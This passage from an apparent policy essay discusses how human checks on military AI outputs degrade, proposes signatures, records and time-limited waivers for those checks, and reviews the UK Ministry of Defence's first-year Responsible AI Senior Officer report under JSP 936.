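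Moving to another theatre can change the human check even if the software works as before. If 10,000 tiles contained 10 launchers instead of 100, checking the flags would still take more than ten hours a day, but only about one flag in 20 would be right. Analysts who see nineteen lorries for every launcher may start to reject flags out of habit.

New people may start using an output without any technical work. If planners start copying a background summary into target files, the software and its error rate stay the same, but the harm rating rises from medium to very high. Someone on the staff has to notice the change, so the people who receive an output should have an easy way to report that they are using it for something new.

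Boardman and McNeish stress that feedback must continue throughout a system's life, particularly after developers retrain a model or a force takes it somewhere new. They also say that rapidly reassessing human control during an operation is an unsolved problem. A unit that has just moved may have one day and 50 images of its own parked vehicles. Even if the software found every vehicle, this test would support only the claim that it misses fewer than about 6% of such vehicles. The test could expose a tool that has stopped working, but it is too small to justify less checking. In the meantime, a low-harm task should go back to having every output checked.

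Some changes are too gradual to trigger a review, such as an enemy's improving camouflage or a slow loss of experienced analysts. Each line on the task list should therefore expire after a set period, perhaps six months, even if nothing seems to have changed.

### Signatures, records and waivers

Different people should sign for different parts of a classification. The officer who owns the task can sign the description and the harm rating, the tester can sign the error rate, and the head of the analysts can confirm that there are enough of them to do the check. The commander then signs the validation class. If the officer who wants the tool could sign for every part, the estimate of how many analysts the check needs would probably match the number available.

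The record for each task should hold these signatures, the model version, the test results, the rule that applies and the expiry date. For each checked output, the system should save the output, the checker's first answer and final decision, the evidence they opened, and the reason for any rejection. Rejected outputs are worth keeping because they supply the next set of planted errors and show investigators whether anyone raised a doubt before an accident.

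In wartime, a commander will sometimes have good reason to relax a check. If an attack is under way and half the analysts are in shelters, insisting on the full procedure could cause more deaths than it prevents. Without an official way to relax the check, people will do it unofficially and leave no record. The limits below are a proposal, not an existing military rule.

- A waiver covers one task and names the step that it drops, such as the second reading.
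- One commander signs it and gives the reason.
- It expires after 72 hours, and any extension needs a signature from the next level up.
- Every output that missed the step carries a label saying so.
- For the kinds of output that always need human validation, a waiver can shorten the check but not remove it.
- It cannot waive a legal duty, such as taking feasible steps to verify a target.

Someone outside the unit should then review a random sample of what went through. Three days of launcher flags comes to 879, and checking 88 of them at three minutes each would take about four and a half hours. If the sample contains many more errors than usual, the targeting cell needs to know at once, because some of the marks may still be in use. A third waiver for the same task in a month suggests that the unit is short of staff and should either find more analysts or use the tool less.

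The 72-hour limit and the other figures are judgements. A shorter limit would make commanders think harder about each waiver, but it would also create more paperwork during a battle, and commanders might stop requesting them.

### What Britain's responsible AI officers report

Britain already has some of the people who could run such a system. Under JSP 936, each of the Ministry of Defence's component organisations, from the Royal Navy to the UK Hydrographic Office, nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Each officer submits an annual statement on how their organisation governs AI, supported by auditable evidence. They do not test or certify systems themselves. The Ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises their first year.

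It describes the work as being at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and most understood well where they were using AI. A minority said they were not yet using it.

In their statements, the officers all identified the same main challenge, a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. This shortage directly affects the human check, because a three-minute review is of very little use if the reviewer cannot recognise a launcher. The officers also reported that high-level policy had not yet been fully turned into guidance for particular uses, and that some organisations lacked the expertise to judge what suppliers were selling them.

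Some organisations have appointed working-level Responsible AI Officers, which may be the most useful development for a headquarters. These officers report incidents, pass on new guidance and can take a problem to the senior officer, much as a flight safety officer does in a squadron. Someone in that post could also maintain the task list, run the planted-error tests and notice when a new model version arrives.

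The UK Ministry of Defence concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. Outsiders cannot easily verify this because the ministry relied on the organisations' own statements and published no count of the uses they refused, the incidents they recorded or the errors their checkers caught. The ministry notes that AI tools helped with spelling and summarisation and that people reviewed the results, but it does not say whether the reviewers compared the summaries with the original statements.
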